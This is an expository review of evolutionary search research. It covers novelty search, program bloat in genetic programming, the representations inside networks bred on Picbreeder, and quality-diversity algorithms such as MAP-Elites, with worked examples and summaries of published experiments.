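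Novelty search can do better than this while gaps remain, because robots that end near a gap leave more offspring. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, therefore argue that a method with an archive should outperform uniform random search in some respects. But they also found that the last few points of a finite space were hard to find by random mutation, and that checking the remaining possibilities one by one was more efficient.

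Whether the search ever becomes completely idle depends on how finely the designer measures behaviour. If positions are recorded as exact coordinates, a robot can always stop somewhere slightly different from every earlier position. Lehman and Stanley lowered the archive's threshold by 5 per cent whenever 2,500 trials passed without a new entry, so the search could keep recording ever smaller discoveries. They concede that such results look underwhelming to a human observer, who sees a robot cross the maze again and stop in a slightly different place.

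Selection can remain as strong as ever after the search has run out of new places, even if novelty scores are smaller. An algorithm that keeps the 100 most novel candidates out of 300 uses only the order of their scores, so it makes the same selection whether those scores are around 50 or around 0.5.

### Selection for mobile offspring

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, asked what this continuing selection favours. They define evolvability as a candidate's capacity to produce, through mutation, offspring that behave in varied ways. To measure it, they divided a maze into 2,500 cells, made 5,000 mutated offspring of each network, and counted the cells where at least one offspring ended. They also measured how evenly the offspring spread over those cells. They used these offspring only for measurement, not in the search.

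The researchers compared two versions of novelty search with three other ways of choosing parents. They ran the comparison over 1,000 generations in each of three environments: the hard maze, a robotic arm that pushes a ball, and a mathematical toy problem.

| How the algorithm chose parents | What happened to evolvability |
|---|---|
| By novelty, storing the most novel offspring in the archive | Rose and stayed high |
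| By novelty, storing random offspring | Rose and stayed high |
| By distance beyond the outer boundary of the explored region | Sometimes rose, then fell |
| By closeness to a goal | Fluctuated at a lower level |
| At random | Fluctuated at a lower level |

Under novelty search, evolvability stayed high long after the population had reached the limits of the space. Doncieux and colleagues explain this by changes in how novel each place is. When robots crowd into one corner, its novelty drops, and another part of the maze becomes comparatively sparse. Suppose one network's offspring all end within one unit of their parent, while another's may end anywhere within 20 units. The second network is more likely to have offspring in whichever area is currently sparse, so its line survives.

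Two further measurements fit this account. Under novelty search, networks were younger and behaved less like their parents than under any other method. Random selection also replaced the population quickly, but the differences between parents and offspring were much smaller.

In the best test of the explanation, the researchers ran novelty search for a while, saved the archive and the population as a reference set, and restarted the search with random networks. They let the reference set keep changing as usual in one condition and froze it in the other, so the algorithm in the second condition always measured novelty against the same old positions. Evolvability dropped sharply after the restart in both conditions but recovered only where the reference set kept changing.

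Freezing the reference set turns novelty into a fixed objective of ending as far as possible from a given list of points. The experiment therefore compares a fixed target with a moving one while keeping the rest of the algorithm the same, and the fixed target was worse at sustaining evolvability. Once the population in the method that rewarded expansion beyond the explored region had reached the borders, the method favoured networks whose offspring stayed there. Selecting for greater reach therefore reduced the variety of offspring.

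Higher evolvability means that a population could do more, but once a search has filled its space, it mainly leads back to places the search has already reached. Evolvability might become valuable if conditions changed. Doncieux and colleagues assume that a population with more varied offspring would adapt faster to a new task, but they didn't test this.

Other researchers have found lower evolvability under novelty search than under a fitness score, in walking robots and in mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that these tasks are too fragile. If nearly every mutation makes the robot fall or hit a wall, its lineage can't keep jumping between distant areas. The corridor study also had a population of only 25. Fitness-based search lets a good network survive long enough to have some working offspring by luck, whereas novelty search soon replaces it. This explanation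 is plausible, but the 2020 experiments didn't test it. If it is correct, the claim in the paper's title applies only to tasks in which mutation often leaves behaviour intact.

### How the choice of behaviour measure wastes trials

Removing two walls cut novelty search's success rate in the hard maze from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. By the algorithm's own measure, the search was still productive because it kept finding new positions outside the maze. Those trials were wasted only if the aim was to solve the maze, and search guided by the distance score did no better at that.

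*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) treats this as a general weakness and says that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. According to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), too detailed a behaviour measure has a similar effect, because the search can then pursue differences unrelated to the task. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) also warns that the size and shape of the behaviour space can greatly affect performance.

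A larger behaviour space doesn't necessarily slow novelty search, though. In the enclosed hard maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position up to 200 times per trial, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour instead of two. Novelty search still solved the maze without a significant loss of speed. Lehman and Stanley think this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which tend to behave in simple ways, so erratic wandering appears only later. The walls also limited the paths a robot could take.

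Very coarse measures worked too. The researchers laid a grid over the maze and treated robots as identical if they ended in the same square. They tried 24 grids, with 40 runs each, and only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. Even with a four-square grid, the search usually succeeded. A 16-square grid was the slowest, at 117,107 trials on average.

Novelty search did worse when its measure of behaviour grouped unrelated places together. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, all positions on a circle around the goal counted as the same behaviour. A robot on the correct route could then score as familiar because another had ended in a dead end at the same distance, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That was still better than rewarding closeness to the goal directly.

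A population can also satisfy a measure without learning anything useful. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot described by the direction it faces at the end. A robot can face every direction by spinning on the spot, so a population could fill this behaviour space without exploring the maze.

Lehman and Stanley's suggestion for evolving a draughts player has the same difficulty. Instead of rewarding wins against a champion, they propose rewarding new ways of losing until these run out and the player can do something new only by winning. There are far more ways to lose a game of draughts than any computer could try, so the plan can work only if the behaviour measure treats most of them as alike, and someone has to decide which ones to treat that way.

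Novelty search therefore still depends on the designer's knowledge, through the choice of behaviour measure. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* says that choosing the measure requires prior knowledge, and *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

### When the archive grows or forgets

The archive grows as the search goes on, and comparing each candidate with it takes more and more processor time, so novelty search inherently tends to use more resources. This growth does not make the candidates larger or more capable.

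The problem is worse in spaces with many dimensions. Bowman and Grindrod grew archives by mutating stored points at random and keeping the results that were at least a minimum distance from every other point. Balls drawn around the points, each with a radius of half that distance, filled 43 per cent of the space in two dimensions, 21 per cent in three and only 0.5 per cent in six. The densest possible arrangements fill 91, 74 and 37 per cent, according to a table in their paper, though their discussion misquotes the first two figures. In six dimensions, the archive therefore had room for many more points that would have counted as new.

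Designers can limit the archive by deleting old entries, but the search may then start to cycle. Suppose the archive can hold robots from only one of two rooms. While it holds robots from the left-hand room, the right-hand room counts as new. After the population moves there, its robots replace the old entries, and the left-hand room counts as new again. The population keeps moving between the rooms and its novelty scores stay high, but the search makes no progress.

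Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, propose a way to detect when a search is forgetting where it has been. They take the behaviours of an earlier generation and divide the average novelty those behaviours would have later by their average novelty at the time. The ratio should be below 1, because a place should be less novel once robots have visited it. If it often rises above 1, the search is forgetting.

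They also propose replacing the archive with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output for every behaviour the search has produced. The two outputs nearly match for familiar behaviours, so a large mismatch indicates that a behaviour is new. This keeps the processing time per generation from growing as the search continues.

A limited archive need not cause problems in a small space. When Lehman and Stanley capped theirs at 250 entries in the hard maze, all 40 runs succeeded, in 38,324 trials on average. Researchers disagree about whether the archive's main purpose is to prevent backtracking. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that the archive can enable backtracking, which is often desirable, and that a key effect is to offset exploration biases, such as those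 caused by a poor behaviour measure. The evolvability experiments give one reason to welcome some backtracking, since return visits to thinly populated areas kept selecting for mobile offspring. Revisiting makes individual trials redundant, but it also helps to preserve the population's capacity for variation.

### Whether novelty is itself an objective

Novelty search maximises a score whose formula the designer sets before the run begins. Lehman and Stanley themselves wrote in 2008 that NEAT nearly always solves the hard maze "when finding novel behavior is the objective". If novelty is just another objective, the maze results show that one objective worked better than another and reveal little about systems without an objective.

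Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, develops this objection by looking at the archive instead of the individual candidate. In his view, the search is for a good archive, one whose points cover the whole space without crowding each other. Bowman and Grindrod similarly describe reach and density as "meta-objectives" that conflict. An archive with points at 0, 2 and 4 covers a corridor of length 4 well, because every place is within 1 of a stored point and the stored points are at least 2 apart. Adding a point at 1 would improve coverage little and increase crowding.

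Wiegand also disputes the claim that novelty search keeps diverging. He ran a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space, with 50 runs per set-up, measuring distances between genomes rather than behaviours. He measured how well the archive covered the space and how well its points were spaced out, and counted a search as converged once the spacing figure overtook the coverage figure. Every version with a separate population converged by this measure within 500 generations.

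Wiegand defines good spacing by the closest pair of points, but he describes his spacing estimate as half the largest distance between any two. In the corridor example, adding a point at 6 would raise this estimate from 2 to 3, even though the closest pair would be no farther apart. The estimate grows whenever the archive spreads outwards, so discovery may not have stopped when the estimate overtakes the coverage figure. His other finding, that coverage levelled off, is better evidence of convergence. His description of the archive's objective doesn't depend on either result.

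Lehman and Stanley reply in their 2011 chapter that an objective in evolutionary computation is usually a point or set of points in the space of candidates, such as the best possible design. Novelty search does not aim at any such point. In the corridor example, ending at 9 scored 7.5 at first but 0.5 a little later, so no behaviour was the goal.

Both sides are partly right. Novelty search has a fixed objective at the level of the archive, because one could judge every archive in a run by the same standard of coverage. It has none for an individual robot, because the value of the robot's behaviour depends on what the others have done. This difference had practical effects in the experiment with the frozen reference set, where the same formula stopped sustaining evolvability once the values of behaviours no longer changed.

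The objection weakens novelty search as a counterexample to the idle-capacity argument. A defender can say that the robots stopped standing still because the designer rewarded new positions, which is a target of a sort. But the objection doesn't help the defender on efficiency. Even if coverage counts as the objective, it doesn't reward saving energy that isn't needed to reach a new place, because an archive covers the maze equally well whether its robots used 40 units of charge or 80.

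## Whether search without a target produces leaner or more wasteful structures

Several comparisons suggest that programs and networks found without a target have fewer unused parts than those evolved for a set task, partly because a fixed target does little to keep structures lean. If the idle-capacity argument held for structure, they should have more, since novelty search does not score candidates on size, just as it does not score robots on energy use.

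### Why programs grow under a fixed target

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually written as trees of instructions. For one maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley used programs built from six instructions. Left, Right and Move steer the robot. The other three each take two branches. IfWallAhead and IfGoalAhead run one of them, and Prog2 runs both in order.

A robot that turns left at walls and otherwise goes straight needs only three nodes:

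`IfWallAhead(Left, Move)`

This longer program steers it in exactly the same way:

`IfWallAhead(Left, IfWallAhead(X, Move))`

The robot reaches the inner test only when there is no wall ahead, so it never runs X. X could be a single instruction or a branch containing thousands.

Genetic programming tends to accumulate such code. Programs often keep getting longer after their scores stop improving, which researchers call bloat. A score that depends only on behaviour doesn't penalise length, but that alone doesn't explain why long programs spread.

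One explanation is that dead code protects working code from crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a branch from another. If the dead code, X, is a single instruction, the program has five nodes and the replacement hits X one time in five. If X has 15 nodes, the chance is 15 in 19. If every hit elsewhere ruins the program, the longer version leaves about four times as many working offspring, although both versions have the same score. The number of copies, *w*, then depends on size, but programs with more dead code leave more copies.

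Crossover usually makes one replacement per offspring, however long the program is, so padding can make that replacement less likely to hit working code. Padding doesn't give this protection in Avida, where each instruction has its own chance of being miscopied.

Another explanation is that there are more long programs than short ones. With these six instructions, there are 3 possible versions of X with one node, 27 with three, 486 with five and 10,935 with seven. All of them leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, so a search that wanders among equally good programs will mostly find long ones. Programs can grow this way even when length gives no advantage, as long as the search allows longer programs. Designers often respond to bloat by capping program length or penalising it in the score.

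### Program size under novelty search

*Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) compared ordinary genetic programming with a version that rewarded only new behaviour. The tasks were a deceptive maze and the artificial ant, a standard test in which a program steers a simulated ant towards food. Novelty search did better on both tasks and evolved smaller program trees in every variation of the tests.

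The crossover explanation suggests why. Dead code helps a program only if offspring that behave like their parent do well. Under novelty search, such offspring usually score poorly because they end up where their parent did. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* adds that small programs use up the simple behaviours early, so the search pursues a larger program only if it does something new. But a useful change can still bring dead code with it, and nothing in novelty search then favours removing that code.

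Timing could also explain part of the difference. Programs bloat over the generations, so they have less time to grow when a method solves the task sooner.

In their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley compared success rates more broadly, on 360 randomly generated mazes. They ran each method ten times per maze, evolving 500 programs for up to 600 generations. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than a distance score or random selection, and it gained more from extra generations. No method reliably solved many mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. Because the experiment did not compare program lengths, it adds evidence about idle search but not idle structure.

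### How pictures grow on Picbreeder

Picbreeder, the website where users breed pictures without a shared goal, offers a different kind of comparison. Each picture is drawn by a small neural network that takes each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a brightness or colour. The network's nodes compute simple functions that produce regular patterns. For example, a Gaussian curve is symmetrical about its centre, so it can make a whole picture symmetrical, and a sine wave can produce stripes.

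Users see 15 pictures at a time and choose one or more as parents. NEAT, the algorithm used in the robot mazes, then mutates the parents' networks and combines them if the user chose more than one parent. The first networks have one hidden node and five connections. Users choose by appearance, so they don't select small networks directly.

Picbreeder users still select images, and each may have a goal for a while. Someone who sets out to breed an egg can switch to a teapot when one appears. Picbreeder is therefore more like a search with changing standards than one with no standards.

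### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) turned six Picbreeder pictures into fixed targets. They used Picbreeder's software and kept its settings where possible, but replaced the users with a score for resemblance to the target. Each run had 150 networks per generation and lasted up to 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if its best picture differed from the target by less than 5.75 per cent on average.

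| Target | Successful runs, out of 20 | Generations on Picbreeder | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the Picbreeder network | Connections in networks bred to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 on average |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 on average |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | 17–26, all failed |
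| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | 23–34, all failed |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | 22–29, all failed |

The ranges for the last three targets come from the ten runs per target that Woolley and Stanley illustrate. For the pictures that evolution could reproduce, the new networks were clearly larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the score, which rewards small local improvements. Each improvement adds a little structure to correct one part of the picture, and the result is a patchwork. On Picbreeder, a user may choose a symmetrical shape long before it resembles anything, and later changes build on the symmetry.

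The hard pictures complicate this account, because their networks grew larger when nobody had set the result in advance. Networks bred to a target ended up at roughly the same size whatever the target was, so they were too large for Simple and much smaller than the original Butterfly and Skull networks. Without an overall target, the Skull's line grew from about 5 connections to 57 in 74 generations, while none of the illustrated runs that aimed at the Skull ended with more than 29.

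The excess in the Simple networks also appeared early. One run succeeded after 440 generations with 23 connections, while the illustrated runs that had not succeeded after 30,000 generations had between 23 and 27. In ordinary bloat, programs would have kept growing. The original came from Picbreeder's first generation and had no time to grow, so a network that has evolved for even a few hundred generations will almost inevitably look wasteful beside it.

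Extra structure seemed to make the search harder. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network for Simple and evolved only its five weights. This worked in 19 of 20 runs, and the median successful run took 135 generations. When the structure also had to evolve, the median was 965.

A count of connections can't show whether the additional ones were idle. Each might have corrected a small error in the picture, in which case the network was inefficient but fully in use. Removing the additional connections one at a time would show whether they were idle.

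### Two networks that draw the same skull

Comparing structure is fairer when the networks produce the same picture. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took three Picbreeder images: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. They trained a new network to copy each image by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After 100,000 rounds, the new networks' images were practically indistinguishable from the originals.

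These networks take only a position in the picture as input, so researchers can display what every hidden neuron computes as a picture. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. None of the 12 layers before the output in the trained copy seems to represent the two sides as symmetrical.

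Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, varying one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and varying another makes it wink. Similar changes to the copy distort the face. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two networks can look identical to an observer and still respond differently when someone intervenes in them.

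Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, such as a separate pattern for each half of the skull. It is entangled because features that should vary independently change together. For example, changing one weight in the apple copy alters the stem, body and colour at once. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

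Fracture is wasteful, but it doesn't necessarily leave parts idle. If a network uses one set of neurons to draw the left half of a skull and another to draw the right, removing either set damages the image. Both sets are therefore in use, even though one shared set could have drawn both halves.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw. They report that GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. The later GPT-4 gets both right. Such errors suggest that a model handles similar sums in different ways, but three trials of each question can't show how it stores arithmetic.

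The skull comparison was also uneven in how the weights were set. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to reproduce the skull in the sparse network that had evolved on Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues therefore converted that network into dense layers, in which every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer, and set the unneeded weights to zero. The copy trained by gradient descent started with random weights on all these connections. Its training rewarded only a matching picture, so nothing in particular pushed those weights to zero.

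### Whether spare structure does harm

These failures show that spare structure can help a search even if the finished result doesn't need it. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) reports the same for a much simpler task, computing the absolute value of a number. A network built by hand needed only two working units in its first layer to do this. Networks of the same effective size failed to learn the function by gradient descent, so Lehman and Stanley used four layers of 20 units.

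Their main experiment tested how further training affects a network that can already draw a picture. They trained it on only part of the picture, first towards a variation such as an open mouth and then back to the original, and repeated this 30 times. The rest of the picture should have stayed intact. In four tests with variations that suited the Picbreeder networks, those networks preserved it better than networks trained by gradient descent did. In a fifth, the target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, and both kinds deteriorated badly.

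The researchers then added spare neurons to each layer of the Picbreeder networks. The new connections started close to zero, so the pictures initially stayed the same. In every Picbreeder task, the networks forgot more when they had more spare neurons. Lehman and Stanley think that training turned these neurons into features that didn't fit the existing structure. Here the fixed objective put idle capacity to use, but in a way that damaged what the network could already do.

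However, search with a target may also produce good structures. In the same study, Lehman and Stanley trained new networks on an objective with an extra term that rewarded them for matching the internal organisation of a Picbreeder network. These networks forgot less than ordinary trained ones, but more than the Picbreeder originals. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) also proposes an addition to the training objective, based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed version.

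Conventional training may also produce tidier structures in other settings. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can keep their predictions about independent parts of a process separate. For five independent parts with three dimensions each, this requires 10 dimensions instead of the 243 needed for a full joint description. Kumar and colleagues ask for this kind of separation, but they also ask that a network store a shared regularity, such as symmetry, only once, which this result doesn't show.

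### Taste, small beginnings and running time

Human taste may explain much of the order inside Picbreeder's networks. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people are drawn to symmetry and other regularities. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before the skull. Users who like symmetrical pictures will favour networks that produce symmetry reliably, because more of those networks' offspring are worth choosing. A community that liked random noise might have bred very different structures, also without a target.

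Human choice affects size in other tasks too. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, people guided novelty search in the robot mazes by picking promising behaviours. They found solutions faster and with smaller networks than novelty search alone. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* tries to replicate Picbreeder using AI models that interpret images in place of the human users. This could show whether people are necessary, but models trained on human pictures and captions may well have absorbed human taste.

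Another possible cause is that NEAT starts with small networks, whereas gradient descent started from a full-sized one. A network that begins with five connections has little room for duplicate patterns, and symmetry that arises early can shape whatever the algorithm adds later. Kumar and colleagues argue that the style of search may matter more than NEAT, because Woolley and Stanley also used NEAT and got bloated networks when they set a target. That evidence is reasonable, but it comes from the simple pictures, whose originals had evolved for at most 12 generations.

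The examples are also few. Kumar and colleagues chose three pictures from the thousands of interesting ones on Picbreeder, and the weight changes they illustrate were selected to show both kinds of network at their best. They published the full set, and they cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that found well-separated features to be common in Picbreeder networks. But Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, co-wrote that study and the four main comparisons above, so independent replication would be valuable.

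The smallest structure is not necessarily the best one. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network for the skull might have no separate control for the mouth. A search that rewarded only compactness could remove that control, since it has no effect on the finished picture's quality.

A compact structure doesn't necessarily run efficiently either. The dead branch X in the maze program takes up memory but no running time, because the robot never runs it. The much shorter `Prog2(Left, Right)` turns the robot left and then back again, which wastes time whenever the program runs it. A neural network's speed depends on its layout as well as its number of connections. Kumar and colleagues note that another researcher had already developed the conversion to dense layers to run NEAT networks efficiently, so the bulkier version of a network may run faster.

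## Quality-diversity: many local contests instead of one target

Novelty search finds new behaviours but has no tendency to improve them. Quality-diversity algorithms also score candidates for quality, but each candidate competes only with others in its niche. The result is a collection of different solutions, each the best the search found in its niche.

### Competing only with similar candidates

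In *Evolving A Diversity Of Creatures Through Novelty Search And Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved both the bodies and the movements of simulated creatures. Such populations tend to end up with a single body plan because, as Lehman and Stanley explain, selection greedily rewards the body that is easiest to exploit. If flat creatures need 10 generations to learn to crawl and tall ones need 100 to learn to walk, the flat ones will take over before the tall ones can walk.

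Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, novelty search with local competition, gives every creature the usual novelty score, based here on differences between bodies, and a second score for how many of its nearest neighbours it outperforms. A slow hopper that beats 12 of the 15 creatures built most like it scores 12, and so does a fast runner that beats 12 similar runners. The algorithm favours a creature if no other creature does at least as well on both scores and better on one. They found that a single run produced a greater variety of working bodies this way than when all creatures competed with each other.

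A creature's survival still depends on the whole population, because the algorithm compares the two scores across all creatures. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) gives an example with four candidates on a line, each with two neighbours.

| Candidate | Behaviour | Quality | Novelty score | Neighbours beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
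| A | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 5.5 | 2 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| D | 21 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |

If the algorithm has to delete one candidate, it deletes C, because B is equally novel and beats more neighbours. Now suppose D is at 22 instead of 21. C's novelty rises to 6, so B no longer dominates it. D's novelty rises to 11.5, so D now dominates A, and the algorithm deletes A instead. D's small gain in novelty has removed the only candidate at the far end of the line, so the remaining behaviours span 12 units instead of 21.

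### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, avoid this problem by dividing the behaviour space into a fixed grid. In their algorithm, MAP-Elites, the user first chooses a quality measure, such as a robot's speed. The user also chooses the features that form the axes of the grid, such as height and weight, and divides each axis into intervals. A cell can hold only one candidate, called its elite. The algorithm then works as follows:

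1. It generates some random candidates, measures their quality and features, and puts each in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random, then copies and mutates the elite in it.
3. It measures the offspring and finds the cell where it belongs.
4. It stores the offspring if that cell is empty or if the offspring scores higher than the elite already there, which it then discards.
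5. It returns to step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

The offspring often belongs in a different cell from its parent, since a mutation may make a robot taller or heavier. A candidate in one cell can therefore be a stepping stone to a candidate in another, much as happened between the linked niches in the soup of Z80 programs. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches for each cell did.

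The grid also solves two problems of novelty search. The search can't cycle between regions, because a filled cell never becomes empty again. The archive can't grow beyond the number of cells either, and placing a new solution takes one lookup instead of a comparison with many stored behaviours. But each additional axis multiplies the number of cells. With ten intervals per axis, two axes give 100 cells and six give a million.

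### Coverage and QD-score on a small grid

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, list three common ways to judge such an archive: the quality of its best member, the number of filled cells (coverage), and the sum of the qualities of all the elites (the QD-score).

Suppose a designer sorts robots by weight and by energy use per minute, and measures quality as speed in metres per minute. After a while the grid looks like this:

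| | Low energy use | Medium energy use | High energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 5 | empty |
| Medium weight | empty | 4 | 6 |
| Heavy | empty | 1 | 3 |

Six of the nine cells are full, so coverage is 6, or 67 per cent. The QD-score is 2 + 5 + 4 + 6 + 1 + 3 = 21. Three newcomers then arrive one after another.

| Newcomer | Speed | Result | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, medium energy use | 4 | Rejected, because the elite's speed is 5 | 6 | 21 |
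| Heavy, medium energy use | 2 | Replaces the elite, whose speed is 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Heavy, low energy use | 0 | Fills an empty cell | 7 | 22 |

The algorithm rejects the fastest of the three robots and accepts one that doesn't move. The motionless robot keeps its place in the grid until another heavy robot with low energy use moves. Until then, it is as likely to become a parent as the fastest robot in the grid.

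Both measures depend on how finely the designer divides the axes. If the designer had cut each cell of the original grid into four, the same six robots would have filled only 17 per cent of the cells. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) propose measures that don't require an artificial division of the space.

### Where the pressure towards efficiency returns

Once a MAP-Elites cell is occupied, a newcomer must beat the current elite to replace it, so every success raises the standard for the next one. Being faster than the elite always helps, however fast that elite is, whereas under a pass mark a creature that already plants early enough gains nothing by planting earlier.

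Whether this makes robots use less energy depends on how the designer treats energy. If quality is the charge left in the battery, a robot that uses less energy replaces the one in its cell. If energy use is an axis, as in the small grid, inefficient robots occupy separate cells, where efficient ones can't replace them. Mouret and Clune give energy per metre as a possible axis, and point out that the algorithm will then look for the fastest robot that is tall, heavy and inefficient. If energy is neither the quality measure nor an axis, saving energy matters only when it also improves the score or moves the robot into another cell.

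Quality also affects reproduction less directly than in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Standard MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the filled cells, so a better elite doesn't have more offspring per round. But it keeps its cell for longer, and offspring that inherit its strengths win more cells. The average number of surviving copies, *w*, therefore still rises with quality, as long as the offspring land in cells that are already filled.

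Luck can weaken this pressure. According to *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023), candidates that happen to do well in a noisy test can hold cells that better candidates should have. For example, a robot that usually moves at 4 metres per minute but reached 6 in its only test will keep out a robot that reliably moves at 5.

### What stays idle

Some cells remain empty throughout a run. According to Mouret and Clune, this can happen because no possible candidate has that combination of features or because the search fails to find one that does. A very heavy robot that uses hardly any energy may be physically impossible, in which case its cell never represented usable capacity. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023) suggests that a behaviour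 space is difficult for this family of algorithms when it contains inaccessible regions.

In a full grid, only trials that improve an elite are useful, and these become rarer. Suppose 1,000 candidates land in one cell and their qualities are independent random numbers. The first fills the cell, the second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. On average, only about 7.5 of the 1,000 will change the archive. Mutating good elites should do better than random draws at first, but once every elite is as good as its cell allows, no further trial can improve the archive.

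Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs a great many trials. They argue that the elites probably share much of their genetic make-up even when they behave differently, and so occupy a small part of the space of possible genomes. Their updated algorithm uses this overlap to get similar or better results with fewer trials.

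### Comparison with other searches

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that classified eight-pixel images by whether both halves contained a target pattern. Quality was the share of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly. One axis of the grid was a wiring measure based on the length of the network's connections, and the other was modularity, the degree to which the network divides into separate groups. The grid had 262,144 cells.

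Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling, running each method 20 times with the same number of trials. MAP-Elites did significantly better on all four of their measures. Three of them measure how many cells a method fills and how good its candidates are for their cells, which MAP-Elites is designed to improve. The fourth is the quality of the single best network. MAP-Elites' better result there is more surprising, because this was the only thing the ordinary algorithm was trying to improve. They think the task is deceptive, and that the ordinary algorithm got stuck because nothing kept its population varied.

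Random sampling came second in coverage, ahead of local competition, and Mouret and Clune can't explain why. They describe their data as preliminary and planned to repeat all the experiments. Since wiring cost was an axis, the algorithm kept networks with high wiring cost as well as those with low wiring cost, so we can learn little from these results about whether it reduces wiring.

### A robot that recovers from damage

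Cully and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used a precomputed map of this kind to help a six-legged robot keep walking after damage. The map predicts the performance of thousands of different behaviours. When damage slows the robot, a learning algorithm uses the map to choose which behaviours to try, and tests them until it finds one that works. The robot adapts in less than two minutes, without diagnosing the damage or relying on a plan prepared for each possible kind.

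A grid of gaits for a six-legged robot could have one axis per leg, showing how much of the time that leg touches the ground. With five intervals per axis, the grid would have 15,625 cells. Some of them would contain gaits that hardly use the front left leg. These may be slower than the best gait on an intact robot, so an ordinary search would discard them, but they could be the fastest available after that leg breaks.

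While the robot is intact, nearly all of this stored repertoire is idle. The gaits take up memory, and finding them took computing time. Nobody knows in advance which leg will fail, so the gaits are valuable in the same way as a tool that an agent builds before it knows its goal.

*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) points out that the method responds only after the damage has occurred, and that the robot may walk badly during the first few trials. That paper instead looks for a single gait that performs well on average over the possible kinds of damage. The robot then needs no repertoire of unused gaits, but it doesn't use the gait that is best for an intact body.

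### When many contests provably help a search for one solution

Qian and colleagues proved that separate contests can help even when the only goal is to find the best solution. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm whose population was as large as the grid. Both algorithms mutated candidates in the same way, but a new candidate had to beat the elite in its own cell under MAP-Elites and the worst member of the whole population under the ordinary algorithm.

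One of their problems is to choose at most *k* of *n* items when each item adds less value the more items have already been chosen. They gave MAP-Elites a single axis, the number of items chosen, so the grid holds the best set found of each size, from zero up. On average, MAP-Elites needs at most on the order of *n*²(log *n* + *k*) trials to reach 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. No algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in a reasonable time unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

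The ordinary algorithm can get stuck at little more than half the best possible score. In one example, a line joins each of 11 red points to each of 19 blue points, and the task is to choose 11 points that touch as many lines as possible. The 11 red points touch all 209 lines, whereas any 11 blue points touch only 121. Swapping one blue point for a red one lowers the total to 119, and at least four points must be swapped at once to raise it above 121. If every set in the population is all blue, the ordinary algorithm rejects any swap of fewer than four points.

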